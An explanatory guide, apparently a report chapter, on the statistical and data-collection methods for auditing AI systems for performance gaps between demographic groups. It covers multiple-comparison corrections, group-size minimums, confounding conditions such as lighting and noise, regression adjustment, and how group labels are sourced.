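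Evaluations often report the largest gap between any two groups as their main result. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), for example, describes a method in which the auditor samples every group and reports this gap. The gap is hard to interpret without the group sizes.

Other summary measures have the same flaw. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) demonstrates that common measures of variation between groups exaggerate the differences, because they ignore sampling error. For the variance of the groups' error rates, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a simple correction:

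corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If the result is negative, the evaluator reports zero. In the example with ten groups of 50, each squared standard error is about 18. If the observed error rates had a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance would be 36. Subtracting 18 would leave a corrected variance of 18, which is a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The same slides warn against comparing uncorrected figures across different ways of grouping people. Smaller groups inflate the figure more, so a finer breakdown can make the same system look less fair.

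A fixed threshold for acceptable gaps can give inconsistent results for small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment that split datasets at random 20 times, trained a model on each split and checked whether a group's rate of favourable predictions was off by more than 10 points. One small group failed the check in roughly half the splits. A test that accounted for group size gave the same result every time.

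### Correcting for multiple comparisons

Ten groups make 45 pairs. If an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% significance level and no real gaps exist, about two of the tests will still show a statistically significant gap.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5%. For 45 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0011. Xiang and colleagues used this correction when they looked for the groups on which image models did best and worst.

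Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect. Telling error rates of 10% and 15% apart takes 686 cases per group for a single comparison, but about 1,470 if the comparison is one of 45. Comparing all 1,234 FHIBE groups with each other would require 760,761 tests. An evaluator can keep the required sample smaller by naming a few important comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

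The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported gaps that are false alarms. The evaluator ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and reports the gaps ranked 1 to k. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the evaluator reports the first three gaps. With the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator would report only the first.

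Evaluators can also test the largest gap directly. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models that shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome. If the largest gap in the real data is bigger than the largest gap in nearly all the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. The tool then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the comparisons chosen in advance.

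The right correction depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) audited the COMPAS reoffending tool on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, using records of 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. They recommend a stricter standard for certifying that a system works adequately for every group, because they consider a false assurance of fairness worse than a false alarm. For certification, they calculate bounds that have a 95% chance of holding for all groups at once. They use bootstrapping to estimate how large the worst error across groups is likely to be, after adjusting for group size. Without that adjustment, the smallest groups would make the bounds too wide to be useful for any group.

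### Minimum group sizes

Some evaluators leave out groups below a minimum size. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the groups with the best and worst results, they considered only those with at least ten people. A minimum size prevents one or two people's results from making a group rank best or worst. It can also protect privacy, since the error rate for a group of one reveals that person's result.

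Ten people still provide very little information. With one error among ten, Wilson's 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.8% to 40.4%. If the benchmark error rate is 10%, a group of ten would need at least four errors to be significantly worse in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A group of 50 would need at least ten errors, which is twice the benchmark rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) plots this kind of limit for rates of unfavourable predictions, showing which disparities an auditor could detect in a group of a given size.

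The ten-person minimum also excludes many people. When FHIBE is divided most finely, at least half of its 1,234 groups have nine images or fewer, so few of those could contain ten people. People with less common pronouns are probably among the most affected. FHIBE has 23 groups by pronoun and age, but only five age groups, so at most ten of the 23 can be for "he" or "she". The median group has 23 images, while the largest has 3,353.

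New York City uses a percentage instead. Its Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that plays a major part in hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and their intersections. For software that selects applicants, this is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any category. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) lets auditors omit the ratio for a category with less than 2% of the data. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the published summary must still give the category's size, its selection or scoring rate, and the reason for omitting the ratio.

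The exclusion is meant for categories too small to give a stable ratio, but a category's percentage share of the data is a poor test of that. In one of DCWP's examples, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, a 75% rate that ties for the highest of any intersectional category. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the impact ratio for white men would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35 with no change in white men's scores.

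In a large dataset, the 2% rule can allow an auditor to exclude groups that are big enough to measure. Among 50,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a category of 999 people, which is enough to measure a rate near 10% to within two percentage points. Small ethnic groups are the most likely to be excluded. Another DCWP example has 2,571 applicants, of whom 41 are Native American or Alaska Native. DCWP calculates a ratio for this group, but an auditor could omit it because the group makes up only 1.6% of the data.

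It is better to publish every group's size, error count and confidence interval, unless this would expose individuals, and to mark the groups that are too small to support a conclusion. KAISEN's software flags groups below its minimum size and does not test them.

### Drawing people with known probabilities

The calculations so far assume that the sample from each group is drawn at random. A probability sample meets this condition because every person or record has a known, nonzero chance of selection. These chances can differ between groups, as they do in a sample with equal numbers from each group, because the evaluator can use weights to correct for known differences.

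Records of a system in use often reach human reviewers for a particular reason, such as a user complaint. Suppose two groups both have a true error rate of 10%, but in one of them a record with an error is three times as likely to reach the evaluator as a record without one. The observed error rate for that group will be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Collecting more records in the same way will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. An evaluator who knew this factor could count each error as a third of a record and recover the 10%.

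Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrate the problem using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100 and chose the ones they preferred. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and the rest averaged 54.1. Kawano and colleagues repeatedly drew samples in which a chosen response was only 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one. They then estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type as if they had sampled at random.

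The estimates remained wrong as the samples grew, and far fewer than 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average. Judging by the sampling rates, the estimates were a little under four points too low. The typical error with random sampling was 2.5 points when a tenth of the responses were sampled and 1.7 points when a fifth were. The selection bias was not extreme, since the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was selected was only about 0.03 in the samples containing 5% of responses. Kawano and colleagues compare the resulting bias to that of a typical online survey panel of volunteers.

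They also point out that an evaluator cannot tell from the labelled sample alone how the selection worked or whether a correction is right. An evaluator with access to a system's full records can avoid this problem by choosing records at random within each group and noting the selection probabilities.

Random selection is harder with people, because they can refuse. A company can invite users at random from its customer list, but the results may still be biased if those who accept differ from those who decline. The company should report the number of invitations and refusals for each group. FHIBE's participants volunteered through commercial data suppliers, so nobody knows what chance each person had of being included. An evaluator can calculate how well a system works on the people in FHIBE, but applying the result to anyone else requires assumptions about how those people came to take part.

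## Varying and recording lighting, pose and other conditions

Even when every group has enough people, a gap between groups can come from the conditions in which the evaluator collected the data. Suppose a face detector misses 5% of faces in good light and 20% in poor light, whoever is in the photograph. Group A is in good light 80% of the time and group B only 40% of the time. The overall error rates are:

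group A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

group B: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

Light confounds the comparison, producing an overall gap of six points even though there is no gap at either light level. Whether the gap matters depends on why the light differed. If members of group B use the system at night more often, they will experience more errors, and they have the most to gain from a detector that works better in the dark. If the evaluator photographed group B in a darker building, the gap will disappear outside the test. The error rates are the same in both cases, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by knowing how people use the system and how the photographs were collected.

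### Three ways to handle conditions

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to account for conditions: matching those of real use, holding them constant, or covering a range of them for every group.

A dataset that matches real use shows what users will experience. In the example, it would give the correct totals of 8% and 14% but would not show that light was the cause. The evaluator would have to assume that the data contain no accidental link between group and light. Barocas and colleagues call this a big assumption and consider the approach suitable only for exploratory evaluations. The approach is comparatively easy, which is why many well-known evaluations have used it.

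Holding a condition constant rules it out as an explanation for a gap between groups. If the evaluator photographs everyone in good light, a difference in light cannot explain a gap between A and B, but the result applies only to good light. Suppose group B's error rate in poor light is 35%, while everything else stays the same. A test in good light alone would find a 5% error rate for both groups, but in real use the detector would miss 23% of faces in group B and 8% in group A.

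Barocas and colleagues similarly warn that glasses might reduce a system's performance more for women than for men. A test that includes only people without glasses would miss this gap. Holding conditions constant is therefore a poor way to show that no gap exists. It is also impossible when the evaluation concerns people who have already used the system.

To cover a range, the evaluator tests every group in both good and poor light. This finds the 15-point gap in poor light and the absence of one in good light. It also lets the evaluator calculate the totals for any mix of the two:

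| Share of photographs in good light | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 11% | 3 points |
| 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 7.5 points |
| 40% | 14% | 23% | 9 points |

The gap between groups "after adjusting for light" depends on how much poor light there is, so it has no single value. The evaluator should report each group's error rate at each light level, along with its overall error rate for the mix of light levels expected in use.

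Barocas and colleagues consider this approach the most conclusive and the best suited to confirmatory evaluations. But it takes more data than the others, and an evaluator may fail to think of a condition that matters. Some conditions are also hard to equalise. An evaluator can move people to a darker room, but can't reasonably ask them to change their hairstyles so that each style is equally common among men and women.

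### Equal scores on representative data

A difference in conditions can also hide a gap. Suppose software for detecting a disease finds 95% of advanced cases and 70% of early cases in group D, but only 85% and 60% in group C. It is ten points worse for group C at each stage. If 70% of the patients in group C have advanced disease, compared with 30% in group D, the totals are:

group C: 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 60% = 77.5%

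group D: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%

An evaluator who compared only the totals would conclude that the software works equally well for both groups. The data could still be representative, since patients in group C may in fact be diagnosed later. If the software instead worked equally well at each stage, finding 95% of advanced cases and 70% of early ones in both groups, it would score 87.5% for C and 77.5% for D.

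Pfohl and colleagues showed that the best possible predictor will generally score differently across groups, even with unlimited data that represent every group accurately.

The fair comparison depends on how the groups differ. If they differ only in their inputs, such as age and symptoms, and a given set of inputs implies the same risk for everyone, the evaluator can compare people with the same inputs. If they differ only in how common the disease is, and the disease looks the same in every group, the evaluator can compare people with the same outcome. This comparison works only if the system does not use group membership as an input. When the relationship between inputs and outcome differs between groups, neither comparison is enough to explain the gap.

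Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to check whether a variable explains a group's result. The evaluator weights the whole test set so that the variable has the same distribution as it does in the group, then compares the two scores. For example, if the detector with a 35% error rate for group B in poor light is tested on equal numbers of photographs of A and B, each photograph gets a weight equal to group B's share of the photographs at that light level, which is one third in good light and three quarters in poor light. The weighted test set then has 40% good light, like group B. The detector's error rate is 20.75% on the weighted test set and 23% on group B. The 2.25-point difference means that light doesn't fully explain group B's result.

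This number is smaller than the nine-point gap in the table because the whole test set includes group B. An evaluator who weighted only group A to match group B's lighting would get 14% and the full nine-point gap.

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census data. Differences in inputs between racial and ethnic groups explained much of the variation in performance when a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, but generally not when a model predicted whether they had public health insurance.

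Weighting requires every group to appear in the conditions the evaluator wants to compare. If group A had only five photographs in poor light, weighting the group to match group B's lighting would give those five photographs 60% of the weight. If it had none, the comparison would be impossible.

Weighting can also hide flaws in how a system was built. Suppose the developer trained the detector on very few dark photographs, so it does badly in poor light for everyone. Group B is photographed in poor light more often and so gets more errors, but the gap disappears once the evaluator controls for light. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't separate errors due to poor training from errors that even the best predictor would make. They recommend using it alongside the ordinary comparison, which would still show the gap.

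### When two datasets disagree

Differences in conditions can lead two evaluations of the same system to opposite conclusions. Xiang and colleagues tested four person detectors on their own dataset, FHIBE, and on Meta's FACET. All four did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE and on lighter-skinned people in FACET. One of them, Faster R-CNN, had these scores for average recall, which measures how completely a detector finds and outlines the people in an image:

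| Dataset | Lightest skin tone | Darkest skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FACET | 0.81 | 0.79 |

FHIBE's detailed labels let Xiang and colleagues look for causes. They used decision trees to find which labels best predicted the detector's score on each image. Body pose, hugging, the shape of the image and the number of visible keypoints were all important. Keypoints are 33 marked positions on the body, such as elbows and ankles, and when few are visible, something is usually hiding part of the person. Among images with many visible keypoints, Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in Faster R-CNN's performance between skin tones.

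This is good evidence that occlusion accounts for much of the gap in FHIBE, though using fewer images also reduces the statistical power to detect a gap. An evaluator would need comparable labels for FACET to establish why it gives the opposite result. Someone with only one of the two datasets could easily have reported a skin tone bias in the wrong direction.

Several models did better on FHIBE's images from Angola than on those from Morocco. The Angolan images had a median of 30 visible keypoints, compared with 25 for the Moroccan ones, and the people in them were closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the frame. Xiang and colleagues conclude that rankings by country may reflect these incidental differences in the dataset more than any bias in the models.

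Even in a very large dataset, which groups have the most errors may still depend on image quality. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In police mugshots, false negatives were most common for Asian and American Indian people. In photographs from US border crossings, they were generally most common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues relate the difference to image quality. The mugshots came from a standardised set-up designed to photograph people of all races well, while the border photographs did not meet the usual standards. The two sets also contain different people, and only the mugshots have labels for race, so image quality may not fully explain the difference.

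In face recognition, an error depends on two photographs, so the evaluator also has to record how they differ. One important difference is the time between them, which may have confounded NIST's results for Asian people. The evaluator should record the date of every photograph and compare groups within bands of elapsed time, such as less than a year and more than five years.

### Planning the collection

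An evaluator who collects new data can prevent most of these problems with a plan made before the first photograph or recording:

1. List the conditions that could affect performance.
2. Choose the most important ones and cross them with every group, so that each group appears in each condition.
3. Set a minimum count for every cell, which is one combination of group and conditions.
4. Let the other conditions vary in the same way for every group, and record them.
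5. Check the overlap between groups before testing the system.

The list of conditions can come from earlier evaluations, user complaints, visits to places where people use the system, and a pilot. The conditions to cross with the groups are those that have a large effect on the system's performance, that differ between groups in real use, or that may affect one group more than another.

Evidence from another dataset can help an evaluator choose which conditions to vary and record, but it may not cover the right ones. Across the tasks that Xiang and colleagues tested with FHIBE, performance differed most with body pose and with how people were interacting with objects or each other. Faster R-CNN's median score was 30% lower for people who were hugging than for people alone in the image, while the largest difference in its median score between skin types was 10%. Lighting and head pose had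 very small effects on average. This doesn't show that light is unimportant for a doorbell camera, because FHIBE's lighting label records the direction of the light but not its strength, and the dataset's rules required photographs clear enough for annotators to mark facial features.

The minimum count for each cell comes from the sample size formula for comparing two error rates. Detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 35% in poor light, with 80% power, takes 138 independent cases per group. An evaluator who also wants to show that poor light harms group B more than group A has to test whether the gap between the groups' error rates is larger in poor light than in good light. With the error rates in the example, that takes about 168 photographs per cell, if every photograph shows a different person.

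Crossing conditions requires more photographs but not more people, because one person can be photographed in every condition. With four groups, two light levels and two head poses, there are 16 cells. At 138 photographs per cell, the evaluator needs 2,208 photographs but only 552 people, each photographed four times. Adding another condition with two levels would double the number of photographs and leave the number of people unchanged. Because the same people appear in good and poor light, differences in age or face shape can't explain the effect of light.

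The order of the photographs should vary from person to person. If everyone is photographed in poor light last, tiredness and impatience will coincide with poor light. Equipment and staff can cause the same problem. If an evaluator collects data from one group in March with one camera, and from another in June with a newer camera, this unintentionally links group to camera. Assigning cameras, sites, staff and time slots at random within each group breaks such links on average.

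When participants take their own photographs, the evaluator can set rules that encourage variety. For FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues accepted at most ten images per person and asked that they be taken at least a day apart, preferably a week. If the gap was under a week, the person had to wear different clothes, be in a different place and take the photograph at a different time of day. Data suppliers had to deliver minimum shares of different poses, but Xiang and colleagues did not tell participants which pose to adopt. The images came from 785 camera models.

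These rules still produced less variety than images taken from the web. Xiang and colleagues measured visual diversity with the Vendi score, which is higher when the images in a set are less alike. FHIBE scored 70, compared with 42 for the second version of Casual Conversations and 151 for the web images in Google's MIAP. People in FHIBE also tend to be close to the camera and centred in the frame, which probably helps explain why models did better on it than on web images for many tasks. Letting conditions vary freely also doesn't guarantee that they will be similar across groups, as the Angolan and Moroccan images show, so important conditions need quotas.

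The overlap check is a table of counts by group and condition. Suppose 500 people from each group took one photograph wherever they liked, and the minimum is 138 per cell:

| | Good light | Poor light |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 |
| Group B | 200 | 300 |

Group A needs 38 more photographs taken in poor light. The evaluator can ask some of its members for another photograph, and should do so before running the system, because knowing the results might influence which photographs the evaluator adds.

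When there are too many conditions for a readable table, the evaluator can fit a simple model that predicts a person's group from the condition labels alone. If the model is nearly always right, the groups' conditions hardly overlap, and no analysis can compare the groups under the same conditions. If it does no better than guessing, the recorded conditions are probably well balanced across groups.

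### What regression can repair

If the mix of conditions still differs between groups, regression can often adjust for it. A regression model estimates the effects of group and condition at the same time. For a system that either succeeds or fails, a suitable model is:

log odds of an error = a + b × group + c × light + d × group × light + u

The odds of an error are p/(1 − p), where p is the error rate. Group is 0 for A and 1 for B, and light is 0 for good and 1 for poor. The term u differs for each person and accounts for having several photographs of the same person. This is a mixed-effects model.

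In the original example, where both groups have error rates of 5% in good light and 20% in poor light, b and d are zero, and light accounts for the whole six-point gap in the model. In the version where group B has a 35% error rate in poor light, b is still zero but d is 0.77. Poor light multiplies the odds of an error by 4.75 for group A and by 10.2 for group B. An analyst who leaves out d forces the group effect to be the same at both light levels, and will miss that group B has a higher error rate only in poor light.

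Regression estimates the group effect less precisely when group and condition are more strongly correlated. In ordinary linear regression without the combined term, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of the estimated group effect by 1/(1 − r²). If 80% of group A's photographs and 40% of group B's have good light, r is 0.41 and the variance rises by a fifth. If the shares were 95% and 5%, r would be 0.9, and the evaluator would need about five times as much data for the same precision as with no correlation.

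If every photograph of group A is in good light and every photograph of group B is in poor light, regression cannot separate the effect of lighting on errors from the effect of group. More photographs of the same kind will not help. Some software will drop one of the two variables and report an estimate for the other, which a careless analyst may mistake for that variable's separate effect.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) has a partial version of this problem. The researchers tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They measured word error rate, which is the number of words the system substitutes, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. These figures are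 years out of date, but the study's design is still instructive.

Koenecke and colleagues matched 2,141 audio clips from Black speakers with the same number from white speakers by age, gender and clip length, so differences in these can explain little of the gap between the groups. They could not match on place, because the interviews came from two separate collections. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina, and the white speakers in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. Because race always coincided with collection and region, regression could not separate its effect from that of a regional accent or a difference in recording quality.

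To test whether the gap arose because the groups used different words or grammar, Koenecke and colleagues also compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. The gap was just as large. Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* reports that Black speakers were again about twice as likely to be misunderstood on these phrases. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in the acoustic models, the parts of the systems that link sounds to words. Comparing identical phrases holds the words constant, but pronunciation and recording quality can still differ.

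They also counted features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many of the Black speakers used to some degree, in 50 clips from each of the three eastern sites:

| Site | Dialect features per word | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Washington, DC | 0.088 | 0.31 |
| Rochester | 0.047 | 0.20 |

Clips with more dialect features tended to have more errors. In Rochester, where speakers used the fewest of these features, the error rate was close to Sacramento's 0.18. This supports pronunciation as a cause, because all three sites belong to the same collection. The evidence isn't conclusive, since recording conditions may have differed between sites and Rochester had only 13 speakers. A new study could settle the question by recording Black and white speakers in the same places with the same microphones.

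### Conditions that are part of belonging to a group

Some conditions, such as hairstyle, differ between groups because of how people live, and adjusting for them can hide a gap that users experience. Xiang and colleagues tested three face verification models, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. All three did worse for people who use "she" pronouns than for people who use "he". One of them, FaceNet, recognised 60% of matching pairs for "she" and 82% for "he", at thresholds that accepted 0.1% of non-matching pairs in each group. They traced the difference to hairstyles, which varied more among people who use "she".

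An evaluator who asked everyone to tie their hair back would find a smaller gap between women and men, but women who change their hairstyles would still have trouble unlocking their phones. Barocas and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to attribute such a gap to gender, because the link between hairstyle and gender is not an accident of the data. Labeling hairstyle still helps to identify the cause. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a developer could make the model robust to changes in hairstyle, which may be better than collecting more training photographs of one group.

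The evaluator should therefore report both the unadjusted gap, which describes what members of each group experience, and the adjusted gap, which helps explain it. If conditions differed between groups only by accident, for example because the evaluator used different cameras for different groups, only the adjusted gap matters.

### How to label conditions

A condition label can come from the camera or recorder, from the participant, from an annotator who looks at the image later, or from a calculation on the file. FHIBE used several of these sources. To check consistency, Xiang and colleagues had two data suppliers label the same 70 images. The table gives their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the labels were identical:

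| Condition | Categories in FHIBE | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body pose | 14 named poses, such as standing or swimming | Participant | 0.89 |
| Camera position | At, above or below eye level | Participant | 0.86 |
| Weather | Seven types, such as fog or rain | Participant | 0.80 |
| Scene | 16 types, such as an indoor workplace | Participant | 0.77 |
| Head pose | Typical if turned and tilted by less than 30°, otherwise atypical | Annotator | 0.71 |
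| Light direction | Above, below, in front, behind, left, right | Participant | 0.62 |
| Camera distance | Five bands of face height in pixels | Calculated from a box around the face | 0.93 for the box |

**Camera metadata.** Digital cameras usually store the date, time, camera model and exposure settings in the image file as Exif data. These labels cost nothing and don't depend on anyone's judgement, although a camera's clock may be wrong. Many apps delete the data when people share a photograph, so the evaluator should ask for original files. Precise times and places can identify people. Xiang and colleagues required cameras that record Exif data, but removed the data before publication and released only the month and a six-hour window for each photograph.

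Participants know things that the image may not show, such as whether a lamp was behind the camera. They should report these when they take the photograph, because they may soon forget them. Simple questions help. Participants could choose several light directions for one image, and people can reasonably disagree about whether light from a high window comes from above or from the left. This probably contributed to the low agreement of 0.62.

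Annotators can apply one definition to every image, but it has to be easy to judge by eye. For head pose, the suppliers agreed on only 71% of images, even with just two categories. If each supplier had labelled 80% of heads as typical, they would have agreed on 68% by chance. A head turned by 28° looks much like one turned by 32°. Storing an estimated angle is better because an analyst can then choose a different cut-off later or leave out the borderline cases.

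Some conditions can be calculated from the image file. FHIBE, for example, labels camera distance by the height of the face in pixels, using bands of 10–49, 50–299, 300–899, 900–1,499, and 1,500 or more. Such a calculation gives the same result every time, but the meaning of the result can change with the equipment. A camera with four times as many pixels makes the same face twice as tall in pixels at the same distance, so people with newer phones will seem to stand closer. If one group tends to have newer phones, the label will partly reflect the phone. Some calculations also use a model, for example to estimate head pose. The evaluator should check that model on each group, because its accuracy may also differ between groups.

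A label can also mean different things in different groups. RetinaFace, a face detector, did slightly worse for people who use "he" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues found that the absence of visible hair was a significant factor. In photographs of people who use "he", having no visible hair often meant baldness, which made the face harder to detect, while for people who use "she" it usually meant close-fitting headwear, which left the outline of the face clear. Separate labels for baldness and headwear would avoid this confusion.

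Labelling errors weaken any adjustment. In the original example, the two groups have the same error rate at each light level. If the evaluator gives a random 20% of the photographs the wrong light level, those labelled as good light will have error rates of 5.9% for group A and 9.1% for group B, and those labelled as poor light will have rates of 12.5% and 17.9%. After adjusting for light, the evaluator would see gaps of 3.2 and 5.4 points that come entirely from the wrong labels.

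### Measuring light

In an evaluation by skin tone, it is a serious mistake to measure light by the brightness of the face in the image. With fixed camera settings, that brightness depends on the light falling on the face multiplied by the share of it that the skin reflects. If one person's skin reflects 40% of the light and another's reflects 15%, the lighter face will be about 2.7 times as bright in the same room.

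An evaluator might label the light as poor whenever the face is darker than a certain brightness. If the lighter-skinned person's face falls below that brightness when the light is under 100 lux (a unit for light falling on a surface), the darker-skinned person's face will fall below it under 267 lux. A room at 200 lux would then be labeled as good light for the lighter-skinned person and poor light for the darker-skinned person.

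This distorts the comparison in both poor and good light, because among photographs with the same lighting label, darker-skinned people will tend to have had more light than lighter-skinned people. If the system needs plenty of light to work on darker skin, the comparison will make the gap look smaller than it is.

The best solution is to measure the light directly with a meter held next to the participant's face, or to use lamps at fixed settings. A cheaper method is to take an extra photograph with a grey card beside the face. The card reflects a known share of the light, usually 18%, so its brightness doesn't depend on who is holding it.

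For existing photographs, the exposure settings give a rough estimate of the scene's brightness, which is approximately proportional to N²/(t × ISO), where N is the aperture number, t is the exposure time and ISO is the camera's sensitivity. At the same aperture, a photograph taken at 1/25 of a second and ISO 1600 implies a scene 64 times darker than one taken at 1/100 of a second and ISO 100. Skin tone can also bias this estimate, because many phones set the exposure by the face and will choose a longer exposure for darker skin. The evaluator can test a few phones on people with different skin tones in the same light to see how large the effect is.

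Facial brightness is still worth recording as a separate variable, but it should not be used as a substitute for recording the light in the room. It may explain why a system fails, since an underexposed face contains less detail.

### Noise, microphones and length of speech

For speech, the main conditions to record are background noise, the microphone, its distance from the speaker, echo, and whether other people are talking. Engineers often summarise noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, which in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power). If the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, the ratio is 20 decibels.

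This measure has the same problem as facial brightness. In a room with 45 decibels of noise, a voice that reaches the microphone at 65 decibels has a ratio of 20 decibels, and a softer voice at 55 decibels has a ratio of 10. If one group tends to speak more softly, its members will seem to be in noisier places. The evaluator should measure the noise separately, for example from a few seconds of silence before each person speaks, and record the voice level as another variable.

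As with cameras, if the evaluator uses one microphone for everyone, it cannot cause a gap between groups, but the results may not apply to other microphones. If participants use their own devices, the evaluator should note each device model and check that each group used a similar range. A good compromise is to record every speaker on a cheap microphone and a good one at the same time. Because the speech is identical, any difference in errors between the two recordings must come from the equipment.

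The length of each utterance can also affect the error rate. *Decoding disparities* tested speech recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general system had a word error rate of 86% for utterances of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than 11, mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker. A group of patients who gave shorter answers would therefore have a higher error rate even if the system handled their voices equally well. The evaluator can calculate length from the transcript and compare groups on utterances of similar length, or ask everyone to read the same sentences. Reading aloud makes the groups easier to compare, but people speak more carefully when they read, so the dataset should also include some ordinary conversation.

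## Labelling who belongs to which group

Group labels are harder to get right than labels for lighting or pose, because people can reasonably disagree about what a group label should record. An evaluator first has to choose between social categories, such as race and gender, and observable properties, such as skin tone and hair length.

### Social categories and observable properties

Barocas and colleagues describe race and gender as categories that people construct and use to tell each other apart. The boundaries of these categories differ between countries and change over time. Skin tone and hair length are visible in a photograph, but the evaluator still has to define them, for example by deciding how short "short" hair is. The ISO/IEC standard for biometric tests similarly separates biological characteristics (sex, age and skin lightness) from social constructs (ethnicity, gender and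 language).

Whether a dataset labels people by race or by skin tone limits what an evaluator can conclude. With race labels, an evaluator can show that a system works worse for a group that already faces discrimination, but not why. Testing by skin tone can help explain why a camera fails on some people, but it does not measure the gap between racial groups, because each group includes a range of skin tones.

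Evaluators often use race as a stand-in for skin tone. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can read too high for people with dark skin. Health records do not consistently include skin pigmentation, so clinicians use self-reported race instead, which *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* calls a misleading proxy.

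Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, measured how well skin lightness distinguishes Black from white people. They tested 181 Black and 164 white volunteers at a US biometrics laboratory with a colorimeter, a hand-held device that measures skin colour under its own light. The best single cut-off for lightness put about 10% of each group on the wrong side. When they estimated lightness from photographs taken with various cameras on various days, 32% fell on the wrong side. The groups would probably have overlapped more if the sample had also included South Asian or Latino people.

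Barocas and colleagues also object to such proxies on ethical grounds. Treating a visible property as a sign of race or gender can suggest that every member of a group has it, or that nobody else does. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone and found four that used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin tone categories.

Recording both race and skin tone lets an evaluator find out which one better explains a difference in error rates. Howard and colleagues describe one earlier study in which face recognition falsely matched Black people more often than white people, and skin tone in the images did not explain the difference. In another, the system more often failed to recognise Black people, and poor images of people with less reflective skin explained this better than race did.

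Sony AI's FHIBE dataset has labels for pronouns and ancestry as well as skin tone. Xiang and colleagues chose pronouns because people usually share them publicly, while gender identity and sex can be sensitive, especially for minorities. They chose ancestry because racial categories vary from country to country. But the results do not translate directly into categories such as "Black" in US law or "female" on an identity document.

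Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. This is a good reason not to treat skin tone as a substitute for ancestry. But some of the increase may be due to chance, because combining six skin types with five ancestry regions produces more groups, and smaller ones.

### Four sources of labels

A label can come from the person concerned, an official record, an observer or an inference:

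| Source | Accuracy | Cost | Coverage | Main ethical objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Best for identity, but depends on the question and on honesty | High if the evaluator has to recruit people | People who can be reached and choose to answer | Disclosure can expose people to harm |
| Official record | Usually good for age, uneven for race | Low once the evaluator has access | Everyone in the records, often with gaps | An institution may have assigned the category |
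| Observer | Fair for visible properties, unreliable for identity | Rises with the number of annotators | Anyone in a usable image or recording | Strangers impose a label |
| Inference | Varies between groups | Very low per person | Nearly everyone | People may be labelled without knowing it |

**Self-reports** are the best evidence of how people identify, but nobody can verify them from a photograph. If an annotator disputes a participant's "she", that shows only that the participant does not look like a woman to that annotator. In the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony AI says that no reliability test was possible for pronouns, ancestry or age, so its staff looked only for systematic errors. Asking the same question again a month later would test only whether the answers are consistent.

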